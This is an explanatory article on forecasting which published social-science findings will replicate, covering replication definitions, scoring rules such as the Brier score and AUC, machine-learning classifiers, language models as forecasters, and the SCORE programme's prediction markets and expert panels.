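# Language models as predictors and judges of research replicability

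## Replication, and how predictions of it are scored

Replication means testing a published claim again with newly collected or independent data, to find out whether the original result was more than luck or error. It is slow because a team has to recruit new participants or find another dataset, rebuild the procedure and run the study from the start. In the social and behavioural sciences, roughly half of the claims tested in several large replication projects were successfully replicated. Repeating every study would cost too much, so researchers have looked for ways to predict which claims are likely to replicate. They have polled other scientists, set up prediction markets (where people trade contracts that pay out if a study replicates, so the price serves as a forecast) and trained statistical classifiers on the outcomes of earlier replications. Since about 2023 they have also used large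 language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

A language model can read a paper in seconds and give an opinion on it for very little money. The value of that opinion depends on what the researchers asked the model and how they scored its answer, both of which vary across published experiments.

### One study, four checks

In an invented study, a team at one university seats 40 students in an exam room full of potted plants and 40 in a bare one. The students in the room with plants score 4 points higher on average. The p-value is 0.03, which means that if plants made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 3 times in 100. The team publishes the claim that plants raise exam marks.

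A colleague who doubts the numbers can ask for the data file and run the same analysis on it. If the 4 points and the 0.03 come out again, the result is reproducible. Many papers fail at this stage or never reach it. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) looked for the data behind 600 papers and found data available for only 144. Of the 143 papers they could assess, 53.6% reproduced precisely and 73.5% at least approximately, which meant within 15% of the original effects or within 0.05 of the original p-values. Miske and colleagues point out that coding mistakes, transcription errors and poor record keeping can all spoil a reproduction. Missing material can too. The approximate rate was 91% where the authors had shared both data and code, and 38% where analysts had to rebuild the dataset from public sources, according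 to *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) by the Center for Open Science, the American non-profit that coordinated the work.

Another analyst might analyse the same data with different but defensible choices, such as leaving out students who arrived late or adjusting for last year's grades. If the gap then shrinks to 2 points and is no longer statistically significant, the claim is reproducible but not robust. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026) took one claim from each of 100 studies and gave each claim to at least five analysts. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, but only 34 of the 100 claims were supported by every analyst who examined them.

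Replication requires testing new students. Suppose a team elsewhere recruits 400 of them, repeats the exam and finds a gap of 0.3 points, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The claim has failed to replicate, even if reanalyzing the original data gives exactly the original numbers.

A soundness rating requires no data. A careful reader of the original paper notices that the students with plants sat the exam in the morning and the others in the afternoon. Time of day could explain the whole gap, so the reader rates the methods as poor support for the claim. Yet a replication that uses the same timetable may well find the 4-point gap again, because it repeats the flaw. Conversely, if students were randomly assigned and both groups sat the exam at the same hour, the methods would be sound, but the first result may still have been a fluke because 80 students is a small sample.

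These distinctions in terminology are recent. In *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025), the Center for Open Science acknowledges that some of its own "reproducibility projects" collected new data and were therefore replications. Readers of older papers have to check whether the researchers meant reproducibility or replicability.

Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, compared reproducibility, robustness and replicability across a large sample of claims and found correlations of 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23 between pairs of them. They caution that the figure for robustness and reproducibility is probably inaccurate, because whether a claim was successfully reproduced partly determined whether it was tested for robustness. Education had the highest replication rate (0.63) and the lowest reproducibility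 rate (0.25), while economics had the lowest replication rate (0.43) and nearly the highest reproducibility rate (0.70), though some of these estimates rest on few papers. So a language model's skill at finding errors in an analysis, or weaknesses in a design, does not show that it can predict replications.

### What counts as a success

The main source on the scale of the problem is *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, by Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026). Their work was part of SCORE, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA funded partly to find out how well people and algorithms forecast replication outcomes. They attempted to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the size originally reported.

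Of the 274 claims, 151 (55.1%) were statistically significant in the original direction when replicated, and 24 were significant in the opposite direction. Some papers supplied several claims, and counting each paper once gives a success rate of 49.3%. The median effect size, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Some shrinkage was bound to happen because the project included only positive results, which are more likely than other results to overestimate an effect by chance.

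The most common definition of a successful replication is a significant result in the original direction. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen definitions, including this one, and the share of papers that replicated ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the definition. In the exam study, suppose the 400 new students show a gap of 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.6. The claim replicates under the most common definition because the gap is significant and in the original direction. It fails under the strictest definition, which requires the original estimate to lie inside the replication's confidence interval, because the original estimate was 4 points.

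If the second team had found only 80 students and seen a gap of 3 points, with an interval from −0.6 to 6.6, both verdicts would reverse. The gap would no longer be significant, but the original estimate of 4 points would be well inside the interval. Pooling the two groups of 80 would give a clearly significant combined gap of 3.5 points, so the same replication would count as a success by meta-analysis, the most generous definition. Tyner and colleagues note that this definition is bound to be generous, since half of the pooled evidence is an original study already known to be positive.

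The verdicts from the thirteen definitions agree only in part. Correlations between pairs of definitions ranged from 0.20 to 0.98, with a median of 0.51. The highest was between statistical significance and the replicators' own judgement of whether the finding had held up, so these researchers seem to have judged by significance.

The accuracy of a replication forecast depends on how replication is defined. A forecast that three in four papers will replicate is almost exactly right under meta-analysis and far too high under the confidence-interval rule. A researcher who asks a language model only "will this replicate?" hasn't specified which outcome it should predict.

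The chance that a replication succeeds also depends on its sample size. In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, Vu and Faridani (2026) estimate that a finding in experimental economics with a p-value of exactly 0.05 has a one-in-four chance of reaching significance again in a replication of the same size. Replications usually have larger samples. They also estimate that in three well-known replication projects, the rules for choosing sample size raised the expected success rate by 30 to 36% compared with same-sized replications. Two forecasters who agree about an effect could therefore give different probabilities if they assume different sample sizes.

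A forecaster predicts the result of one further study, which does not settle whether the original claim is true. Tyner and colleagues stress that a replication can miss a real effect because of sampling error or an unnoticed difference in the setting, and that it can also repeat the original study's mistakes.

### What researchers have asked of the models

In the simplest method, a researcher gives the model a claim, an abstract or a whole paper and asks for the probability, from 0 to 1, that the finding will replicate. In the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a public competition that opened in 2025, this number is called a confidence score, and replication means re-testing the claim with entirely different data. Researchers can also average the answers of many models or many runs. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites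 evidence that such "crowds" of language models match or come close to human forecasting crowds. An obvious risk is contamination, where the model has already seen the outcome in its training data.

Researchers can have a language model simulate a study's participants instead of asking it for a forecast. The model answers the original questionnaire many times, as if it were the people in the study, and the researcher runs a statistical test on the answers. If the effect appears among the simulated participants, that counts as a prediction that it will appear among real ones. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, did this for 14 studies that human teams had already tried to replicate, 9 of them successfully. The method tests the claimed behaviour and does not consider how well the original study was run.

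A researcher can also train a model on papers whose replication results are known, then test it on claims kept out of the training set. There are few examples to train on by the standards of machine learning. The organisers of the challenge drew on a database of a little over 3,000 replication effects and began by releasing a curated set of 300.

Finally, researchers have asked models to rate a study's methods. *ChatGPT struggles to recognize reproducible science* gave GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, the methods sections of 158 articles to rate. These soundness ratings do not translate directly into forecasts, so 7 out of 10 for methods does not mean a 70% chance of replication. Finding out how informative they are requires comparing them with replication outcomes or with human experts' ratings.

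Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences using large language models*, had models reanalyse the data of 180 published studies and compared the results with the original findings. This tests reproducibility, and success at it is weak evidence that a model can forecast whether a study will replicate.

### Scoring rules

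For probabilities the usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome. With $N$ claims, forecasts $p_i$, and outcomes $y_i$ equal to 1 for a claim that replicated and 0 for one that did not,

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2 .$$

A lower score is better, and 0 is perfect. Suppose three claims have forecasts of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and only the first replicates. The squared gaps between forecast and outcome are 0.04, 0.36 and 0.09, and their mean is 0.163. Most of that comes from the 0.6 forecast, the only one on the wrong side of 0.5. Someone who answers 0.5 to everything is off by 0.5 every time and always scores 0.25, so the organisers of the challenge use 0.25 as their no-information baseline.

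The Brier score gives a forecaster no reason to exaggerate or to hedge. If she believes that the chance is $q$ and reports $p$, her expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2,$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

A single number does hide the reason for a good or bad result. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation of a formula from weather forecasting, first published in 1973, that splits the score into three parts. Group the claims by the forecast they received. Let $P_k$ be the forecast in group $k$, $n_k$ the number of claims in it, $f_k$ the share of them that replicated, and $\bar f$ the base rate, meaning the share that replicated in the whole set. Then

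$$B = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - P_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - \bar f)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar f(1-\bar f)}_{\text{uncertainty}} .$$

Calibration error is the distance between stated probabilities and observed rates. Siegert uses the older name for this term, "reliability", although a high value is bad. Resolution is larger when claims with high forecasts and claims with low forecasts replicate at different rates. Uncertainty depends only on the test set and peaks at 0.25, when half of the claims replicate.

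Ten invented claims show the parts at work.

| Forecast | Claims | Replicated | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 5 | 1 | 20% |

The base rate is 0.4, so uncertainty is 0.24. Calibration error is 0.025, since the forecasts were too high by 0.2 in one group and by 0.1 in the other. Resolution is 0.04. The Brier score is 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.225.

This forecaster separated claims that replicate 60% of the time from claims that replicate 20% of the time, which would help anyone deciding what to re-test, but its Brier score is only 0.015 better than that of a constant answer of 0.4. When about half of the claims replicate, Brier scores tend to fall slightly below 0.25, and small differences can reflect a fair amount of skill, or noise if the test set is small. On 70 real replications, Vu and Faridani report scores of 0.220 for prediction markets and 0.216 for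 their own statistical model, which used only the original studies' test statistics.

The same arithmetic explains why a constant forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25. All the claims fall into one group, so resolution is zero. If the replication rate is $\bar f$, calibration error is $(\bar f - 0.5)^2$ and uncertainty is $\bar f(1-\bar f)$, which always add up to 0.25. In a related example from Vu and Faridani, 30% of studies replicate and a forecaster says 0.30 every time. She is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21, but she can't tell which studies will replicate. A model can therefore beat 0.25 with just a decent guess at the base rate, and this gets easier the further the base rate is from a half. It hardly mattered in the three rounds of the challenge, because the replication rates were 52%, 55% and 46%. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*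 puts the uncertainty term at 0.249, 0.247 and 0.249.

A forecaster's score can depend a good deal on how replication success is defined. With the rates that Tyner and colleagues found, a forecaster who said 0.75 for every paper would score about 0.19 under meta-analysis and 0.42 under the confidence-interval rule.

The split needs several claims per forecast value. In the three-claim example, every forecast is different, so each group holds one claim and the formula gives the highest possible resolution regardless of skill. Analysts therefore sort forecasts into bins, such as 0.3 to 0.4, and compare replication rates between bins. With a hundred claims and ten bins, each rate is based on about ten outcomes, so an uneven calibration chart is weak evidence that the model is badly calibrated.

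Some experiments report AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen replicated claim has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The ten-claim example has 24 pairs of one replicated and one failed claim. The replicated claim has the higher forecast in 12 pairs, the same forecast in 10 and the lower forecast in 2, so the AUC is 17/24, or 0.71. AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts. Dividing the earlier example's forecasts of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 by ten leaves the AUC at a perfect 1 but worsens the Brier score from 0.163 to 0.284. Order may be enough for a funder choosing which ten studies to re-test first, but a reader deciding how far to trust one particular claim also needs the forecasts to be calibrated.

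Other experiments produce only a yes or a no, or turn probabilities into one with a cut-off. Precision is then the share of "will replicate" answers that were right, and recall is the share of replicated claims that got that answer. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} .$$

With a cut-off at 0.5, the ten-claim forecaster has a precision of 3/5, a recall of 3/4 and an F1 of 0.67.

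F1 is easy to misread because the score from guessing depends on the mix of outcomes and on which outcome is being detected. Saynova and colleagues report F1 values of up to 77% for their simulated participants, using models from before 2025. Their test set held 9 successes and 5 failures. Answering "will replicate" all 14 times would give a precision of 9/14, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 78%. If the aim is to detect failures, as it would be for a tool meant to flag weak studies, answering "will fail" every time gives an F1 of 53%, and 77% looks much better.

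## Classifiers trained on replicated studies before language models were used

By 2019, replication teams had finished enough studies to train a classifier, though the datasets were small, with about 100 to 400 studies depending on the project. Researchers disagreed about whether to train classifiers on a paper's statistics or its words.

### Study features and a random forest

Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, combined four replication projects in psychology and experimental economics. After dropping studies with missing values, they had 131 pairs of an original study and its replication. By the usual definition of success, a significant result in the same direction as the original, 56 replications succeeded and 75 failed, so always predicting failure would be right 57% of the time.

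For each pair they recorded the original p-value, effect size and sample size, and whether the claim concerned a main effect or an interaction (an effect that depends on a second variable, for example when plants help only anxious students). They added descriptive facts such as the number of citations, the authors' seniority, the paper's length and how participants were paid. They also included what was known about the replication before it began. They had no theory about any of these variables and gathered as many as they could.

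Their best-performing method was a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees. Each tree sorts studies into groups through a short series of cut-offs, using its own random selection of variables. The invented exam study had 80 students, a p-value of 0.03 and a single main effect. One tree might split the training studies first at a sample size of 100 and then by main effect or interaction. The exam study falls among the small studies with a main effect, and if 9 of the 20 training studies in that group replicated, the tree's forecast is 0.45. Another tree might split at a p-value of 0.01 and then by the length of the paper, and forecast 0.30. Altmejd and colleagues averaged 1,001 trees. A single tree tends to fit accidents of its training data, but the trees differ, so averaging cancels out many of those accidents.

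A forest will look accurate on the studies used to build it, so the team used cross-validation to test it on other studies. They split the 131 studies into five parts, built the forest on four and scored it on the fifth, repeating this until each part had been held out once. To choose the forest's settings, they ran a second round of cross-validation within the four training parts. They reshuffled the studies and repeated the whole procedure until they had 100 results.

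The random forest had an accuracy of 70% and an AUC of 0.77 on the held-out studies. It correctly predicted 80% of the failures but only 56% of the successes. Even a forecaster who knew which effects were real could not be expected to reach 100% accuracy, because a replication with a 90% chance of detecting a real effect misses it one time in ten.

Cross-validation on this scale shows that the forest found a pattern that holds beyond the studies it was trained on, but it gives only a rough estimate of how strong the pattern is. Even if the 131 studies were a random sample, the margin of error on 70% would be about plus or minus 8 percentage points, and the 100 reshuffles don't narrow it because they all reuse the same studies. Altmejd and colleagues also used the held-out results to choose the random forest over other algorithms, which they acknowledge may have made it look better than it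 is. Cross-validation also can't show how the forest would do on a kind of study missing from the pool, such as a household survey.

They therefore registered forecasts for 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science* before another team replicated them. The random forest got 15 right, or 71%, with an AUC of 0.73. These results agree well with the cross-validated figures, but with only 21 studies, the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy runs from about 50% to 86%.

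On 55 of the training studies, prediction markets were right 65.5% of the time, slightly less often than the forest. The markets did better on the 21 new studies, where the average gap between forecast and outcome (1 for a successful replication, 0 for a failure) was 0.30 for the markets, 0.35 for a survey of researchers and 0.43 for the forest. When the forest and the markets disagreed, the forest had often wrongly predicted a failure.

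The three most useful variables were the original study's p-value, its effect size and its statistical power calculated after the fact, which carry nearly the same information. A random forest given only the p-value and effect size did worse than the one given every variable, so the other variables added some information. One of them was the type of effect. Only 8 of 41 interactions replicated, compared with 48 of the other 90 claims. Altmejd and colleagues suspect that researchers who fail to find a main effect sometimes report an interaction that appears in part of the data. They also note that interactions need larger samples, so the replications may have been too small to detect them.

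### From words to a score

A text classifier must first turn a paper into numbers. One tool for this is word2vec, a program that uses a large body of writing to give each word a list of numbers, called a vector. It adjusts the vectors until they are good at predicting which words occur near each other. Words used in similar surroundings, such as "participants" and "subjects", end up with similar vectors.

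The simplest way to represent a whole passage is to average the vectors of its words. If the passage has $W$ words with vectors $v_1, \dots, v_W$, a logistic regression can then turn the average into a probability:

$$\bar v = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{j=1}^{W} v_j, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\beta\cdot\bar v)}} .$$

The training data determine the constant $b$ and the weights $\beta$. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and the words of a four-word passage have the vectors (0.8, 0.2), (0.6, 0.0), (−0.2, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.4). Their average is (0.4, 0.3). With weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.4, the sum is 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.1, and the forecast is 0.52.

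Averaging discards word order, so "The effect was large, not small" and "the effect was small, not large" get the same score. The score depends only on which sorts of words a paper uses and how often, so the classifier cannot trace an argument or detect a missing control group.

In *Estimating the deep replicability of scientific findings using human and artificial intelligence*, Yang, Wu and Uzzi (2020) trained a classifier on 96 studies from a large psychology replication project published in 2015. One version used the narrative text without the numbers, another used the reported statistics, and a third used both. Tested on 317 other replicated studies from psychology and economics, the classifier had an accuracy of 0.65 to 0.78. This test was more demanding than splitting a single set of studies into training and test groups, because other teams had chosen and run most of the test studies.

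Yang and colleagues found that the version trained on text was more accurate than the version trained on statistics. Uzzi later went further, saying in Kellogg Insight's *How AI Can Help Researchers Navigate the "Replication Crisis"* (2023), a magazine article from his business school, that the numerical values were "basically uncorrelated with replication". That is hard to reconcile with the data of Altmejd and colleagues, most of which came from the same psychology project. They found modest rank correlations with replication success, 0.38 for the original p-value and 0.26 for the original effect size (ignoring signs).

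The training labels came from the replication teams' judgement of whether each study had replicated. In *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, a philosopher's critique of automated tools for evaluating science, Lee (2026) objects that a classifier trained on these labels forecasts whether a new study would give the same result, yet Yang and colleagues later recommended it for judging how much confidence a finding deserves. Some epidemiologists prefer pooled evidence for that purpose. In the 2015 project, the teams judged that 39% of the studies had replicated, close to the 36% that were significant in the original direction, but 68% showed a significant effect when the original and replication data were pooled.

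Lee grants that replicators may have good reason to distrust pooling. Her point about how the label was chosen is harder to answer. Yang and colleagues used the replication teams' judgement as the label partly because every replication reported one, which gave them 413 studies for training and testing. They acknowledged that even this was a small number for machine learning.

### Does wording add anything to the statistics?

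A paper's text may predict replication only because it reflects metadata such as the discipline. Social psychologists, for example, write differently from economists, and their studies replicate at different rates. To separate language from metadata as predictors, Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues (2024), in *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science*, collected 299 studies that had been replicated, 42% of them successfully. They recorded the discipline, 45 topic keywords, the year, the authors' number, sex and rank, citations, the type of effect, sample size, effect size, p-value, and which project had run the replication.

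To represent the text, they trained word2vec on 2,420 articles from the same journal issues, so that the word vectors would reflect academic usage, and averaged the 100-number vectors of the words in each passage. They added counts from a standard set of psychological word lists, a readability score and a measure of how closely the text is structured like a story. They used logistic regression with a ridge penalty, which keeps the weights close to zero unless the data strongly favour larger ones. Without a constraint of this kind, a hundred weights fitted to about 240 training studies would mostly fit noise.

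They trained the classifier on 80% of the studies, tested it on the rest and repeated this with 10,000 random splits. They kept studies from the same article together in either the training or the test set, so training on some of an article's studies could not improve the classifier's predictions for the others. The average AUCs were as follows.

| Inputs | Text describing the replicated study | Full article | Abstract only |
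|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.696 | 0.696 | 0.675 |
| Word vectors | 0.703 | 0.699 | 0.646 |
| Metadata and all text measures | 0.725 | 0.716 | 0.666 |

The abstract column covers fewer studies because some articles had no abstract or a very short one. The words alone did about as well as all the metadata, and adding the words to the metadata raised the AUC by 0.03. Abstracts added nothing, which matters for screening papers from abstracts in a database.

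A gain of 0.03 is small compared with the variation between splits, whose standard deviation was 0.06. The combined model beat the metadata-only model in 70% of the splits, but the splits all draw on the same 299 studies, so this doesn't amount to 70% confidence that wording helps. A separate test by date gives the finding more support. Herzenstein and colleagues trained on articles published before 2012 and tested on 63 studies from later articles, and the AUC rose from 0.67 with metadata alone to 0.82 when they added the text of the study. With so few test studies, part of that increase may be luck.

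Herzenstein and colleagues then examined which features of the language predicted replication, controlling for the metadata. Studies that replicated had more quantifiers ("each", "more"), more prepositions and more words expressing certainty. Studies that failed to replicate had more positive words ("strong", "important") and more abstract language, and they tended to follow a storyline in which a tension builds and then resolves. Herzenstein and colleagues suggest that authors have a hunch about which of their results are solid, and that this hunch affects how they write. Munafò, a psychologist who traded in one of the early prediction markets, finds this plausible in *Predicting replicability* (2025).

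The evidence for the hunch is weaker than the evidence that wording predicts replication at all. Some of the word lists linked to failure seem to reflect subject matter, despite the controls for topic. The list for "feel", for instance, was represented mainly by words such as "hand", "weight" and "round", which could come from one line of experiments on touch and judgement.

To hold the authors and topic constant, Herzenstein and colleagues also compared studies within six articles that each contained at least one study that replicated and at least one that did not. Of 62 text measures, 26 differed by more than 0.3 standard deviations between the two groups. They call this analysis cursory, but the evidence is probably even weaker than that suggests, because with only six pairs and no true difference, about half of such measures would differ by more than 0.3 by chance.

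### Scoring 14,000 papers

Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023), in *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, enlarged the training set for a text classifier to 388 replicated studies and then scored papers that nobody had replicated. The 14,126 papers they scored were almost everything published in six leading psychology journals over twenty years. The average replicability score was 0.42. Experiments averaged about 0.39 and other kinds of study about 0.50. Personality psychology was high among the subfields, at 0.55. Authors with more publications and citations had higher scores, but the prestige of their university made no difference. Papers that had attracted more media attention had lower scores.

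These findings describe the classifier's scores, and they tell us about replication only to the extent that the classifier works on papers unlike those in its training set. On replicated studies it had an AUC of 0.74 and was right 68% of the time. (Kellogg Insight's article gives the accuracy as about 75%, which is closer to the AUC.) The average score of 0.42 is particularly weak evidence about psychology as a whole, because a classifier with little useful information gives most papers a score near the success rate of its training data. The success rate in Herzenstein and colleagues' similar collection was also 42%, so the average may largely reflect which studies replicators happened to choose.

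Two groups published criticisms in the same journal. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, obtained the data and part of the code and rebuilt the classifier. They found 37 duplicate entries among the 388, and three papers labelled both "yes" and "no" because different replications disagreed. If one copy of a duplicated paper is in the training set and another is in the test set, the classifier can score well without having found any general pattern.

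Statisticians call this leakage, and it can account for the results of a whole literature. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined papers in which complex models appeared to predict civil wars better than older methods. The advantage disappeared once they corrected the leakage.

The duplicates seem to have done little damage here. The rebuilt classifier had an AUC of 0.68 with the duplicates left in, and a cleaned version with 348 papers reached 0.76. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos changed the method as well as the data, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that duplicates had inflated the original result.

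They also found that the scores vary with writing style. Among 100 papers, the score rose with the number of nouns and fell with the number of named entities. Of 220 common measures of language, 75 correlated significantly with the score, and five still did after correction for multiple testing. Style may carry real information, as Herzenstein and colleagues found, but its link with the scores complicates comparisons between subfields. Journals have their own house styles and length limits, and the journal largely determined which subfield a paper was assigned to, so a difference in scores between personality and social psychology could partly come from differences in editing.

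Crockett, Bai and colleagues argued more broadly in *The limitations of machine learning models for predicting scientific replicability* (2023) that 388 papers are far too few, since developers use orders of magnitude more data for much simpler tasks. They added that small samples can inflate estimates of accuracy, just as they inflate false positives in psychology. Two of the signatories expanded on the letter in a newsletter article, AI Snake Oil's *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability*. The training papers came mostly from prestigious journals, and each had seemed important enough for someone to replicate. The 14,126 papers came from other journals and subfields, and small shifts of that kind can greatly change a classifier's accuracy.

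*Reply to Crockett et al. and Mottelson and Kontogiorgos* (2023) defends the scientific value of machine learning for replication research. Its main defence of using the classifier on unfamiliar papers is a check in which the classifier was trained on one subfield and tested on another. The critics respond that every subfield in that check still consists of papers that replicators had picked out. The check is real evidence that the classifier learns more than the habits of one subfield, and the test by date in Herzenstein and colleagues' data supports the same conclusion. But neither test covers papers that no replicator would have chosen, and three AI systems built for the SCORE programme failed to tell replicable claims from non-replicable ones on fresh material.

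The classifier also gives one score to a whole paper. Psychology papers often report several studies, and some can replicate while others fail, as happened in six articles that Herzenstein and colleagues found. A single score must be wrong about part of such a paper. Their results also suggest that scoring the whole paper loses information, because the passage describing the replicated study predicted the replication's outcome slightly better than the full article did.

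Crockett and colleagues also warned that errors could fall unequally on different groups of researchers. In 2020 Yang and colleagues had reported finding no bias by topic, journal or discipline, but those checks don't cover differences between groups of authors. According to the newsletter, which gives the critics' own account, the researchers they had criticized replied that it was weird to cite a Jim Crow law, when the citation was to Ruha Benjamin's book *Race After Technology*, whose subtitle mentions a "New Jim Code".

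Bias against methods is easier to see in the published numbers. A funder who used the scores would have put experiments at a disadvantage of about 11 points against other designs. Experiments may in fact replicate less often, since journals that print only significant results accumulate chance findings. The gap may also come from the way people write up experiments, and the scores alone are not enough to separate the two explanations.

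How much this matters depends on how people use the scores. Wu and colleagues presented the classifier as a way to choose which studies to replicate by hand, where a mistake means one badly chosen replication. In Kellogg Insight's article, Uzzi went further and proposed it for funding agencies, for studies too long or too specialised to repeat, and for authors who want to check a paper before submitting it. Studies that are hard to repeat are the least likely to resemble the training set. Authors who can check their scores could also reword a paper until its score rose, without collecting more data. Altmejd and colleagues anticipated a similar problem in 2019. Longer papers in their data replicated less often, and they expected length to gradually stop predicting replication if authors shortened their papers to raise their scores.

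## The SCORE programme: human forecasters and algorithms on the same claims

The early classifiers learned from a few hundred finished replications, most of them in psychology. SCORE's researchers sampled claims from 3,900 papers in fields from criminology to finance, according to the Center for Open Science. Two teams collected human forecasts and three built algorithms, all for claims from this pool. Researchers attempted to replicate only a small share of those claims.

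### From opinions to a probability

Replication Markets, one of the two human teams, combined paid surveys with a prediction market. If each contract pays one token for a successful replication, a trader who thinks the chance of success is 0.6 expects to profit by buying below 0.6 tokens or selling above that price. Trading therefore moves the price towards the traders' combined opinion.

A claim may attract only a few dozen traders, too few to guarantee every buyer a seller. Organisers therefore use a program that always offers to trade and adjusts its price after each deal. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability—Analysis of survey and prediction market data from large-scale forecasting projects*, describe four earlier projects that set prices by a formula called the logarithmic market scoring rule. If traders hold $q_1$ contracts on success and $q_0$ on failure,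 a success contract costs

$$p = \frac{e^{q_1/b}}{e^{q_1/b}+e^{q_0/b}},$$

where a larger $b$ makes the price move more slowly. The buyer of several contracts pays the increase in $b\ln(e^{q_1/b}+e^{q_0/b})$.

Suppose a market on the invented exam study opens at 0.50 with $b = 10$. A trader who believes the chance is 0.60 buys four success contracts for 2.20 tokens, which pushes the price to 0.60. She expects them to pay 4 × 0.60 = 2.40 tokens, a gain of 0.20. A fifth contract would cost more than 0.60, so she stops. Until the market closes, traders who disagree can push the price back.

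The other human team, repliCATS, had small groups discuss each claim using the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each participant reads the paper alone and gives the lowest and highest plausible probabilities and a best estimate, with reasons. The group then sees everyone's numbers and reasons and discusses them. Each person privately makes a second estimate, and a formula combines the second estimates into one forecast.

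Four readers of the exam study might start with estimates of 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.35, an average of 0.575. The most doubtful reader points out that 80 students is a small sample, and the second estimates are 0.50, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.35, an average of 0.45. In a market she could have pushed the price down, but the others would have seen only the new price, not her reason. However, a persuasive reader with a bad argument could also move everyone's estimates in a discussion.

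The estimates can be averaged, or combined in other ways, such as by giving more weight to people who state narrow ranges. *repliCATS-SCORE* (Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) contains the team's forecasts for 4,000 claims, combined using 38 methods.

### Accuracy on 37 replications

*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) provides the main comparison of the two methods. Both teams, Replication Markets and repliCATS, forecast about 3,000 papers, and 37 independent, high-powered replications were available to check their forecasts. Each team had a median AUC of 0.76. Replication Markets was right on 27 of the 37 claims (73%) and repliCATS on 25 (68%).

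The AUC is also uncertain. For an AUC of $A$ with $n_1$ replicated and $n_0$ failed claims, a standard approximation to its squared standard error is

$$SE^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)\left(\frac{A}{2-A}-A^2\right) + (n_0-1)\left(\frac{2A^2}{1+A}-A^2\right)}{n_1 n_0}.$$

If the 37 outcomes split about evenly, say 19 and 18, the standard error of the AUC is 0.079 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.92, so the forecasters almost certainly did better than guessing. The interval is wide because the 342 pairs of one replicated and one failed claim reuse the same 37 claims. It contains the AUCs of 0.77 and 0.74 from the random forest and the text classifier on their own test sets, so these results can't show whether people or the older classifiers forecast better. The intervals for the share of correct answers are roughly 57% to 85% for Replication Markets and 51% to 80% for repliCATS.

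Mody and colleagues give ranges beside their medians, apparently because each team had several formulas for producing a final forecast. Accuracy ranged from 68% to 76% for Replication Markets and from 59% to 78% for repliCATS. The Center for Open Science quoted only the best figures in its press release, and seems to have swapped the two teams. With 38 formulas tested on 37 outcomes, the best one's lead will be partly due to luck, so the median is a better guide to the accuracy a funder would get by picking a formula in advance.

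The New York Times (2026) reported a larger test, in which experts correctly predicted the outcomes of about three-quarters of 132 replications. A sample of that size would cut the margin of error to about 7 percentage points, but Mody and colleagues report 37 replications.

Abatayo and colleagues, in *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, correlated replication outcomes with several sets of human and machine predictions from SCORE. The correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.47, with a median of 0.23. Mody and colleagues' AUC of 0.76 is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.45, near the top of that range, if half of the claims replicate and the forecasts are roughly bell-shaped. A typical SCORE prediction was considerably less informative.

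### Optimism and the original p-value

Earlier markets give a larger sample. Gordon and colleagues pooled forecasts of 103 findings from four replication projects in psychology, economics and social science, with more than 15,000 trades and survey answers. If a forecast above 0.5 counts as predicting successful replication and one below 0.5 as predicting failure, closing market prices were correct for 75 findings (73%) and average survey answers for 68 (66%). That difference could easily be due to chance.

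Both methods overestimated the replication rate. The average price was 0.63 and the average survey answer 0.61, but only 49% of the findings replicated. Low prices were therefore more reliable than high ones. Only 3 of the 31 findings priced below 0.5 replicated, while about a third of those priced above 0.5 failed. Some of those failures may have been real effects that the replications were too small to detect. Subtracting 0.14 from every price would have removed the average bias and improved the Brier score by about 0.02, but nobody could have known the right correction beforehand.

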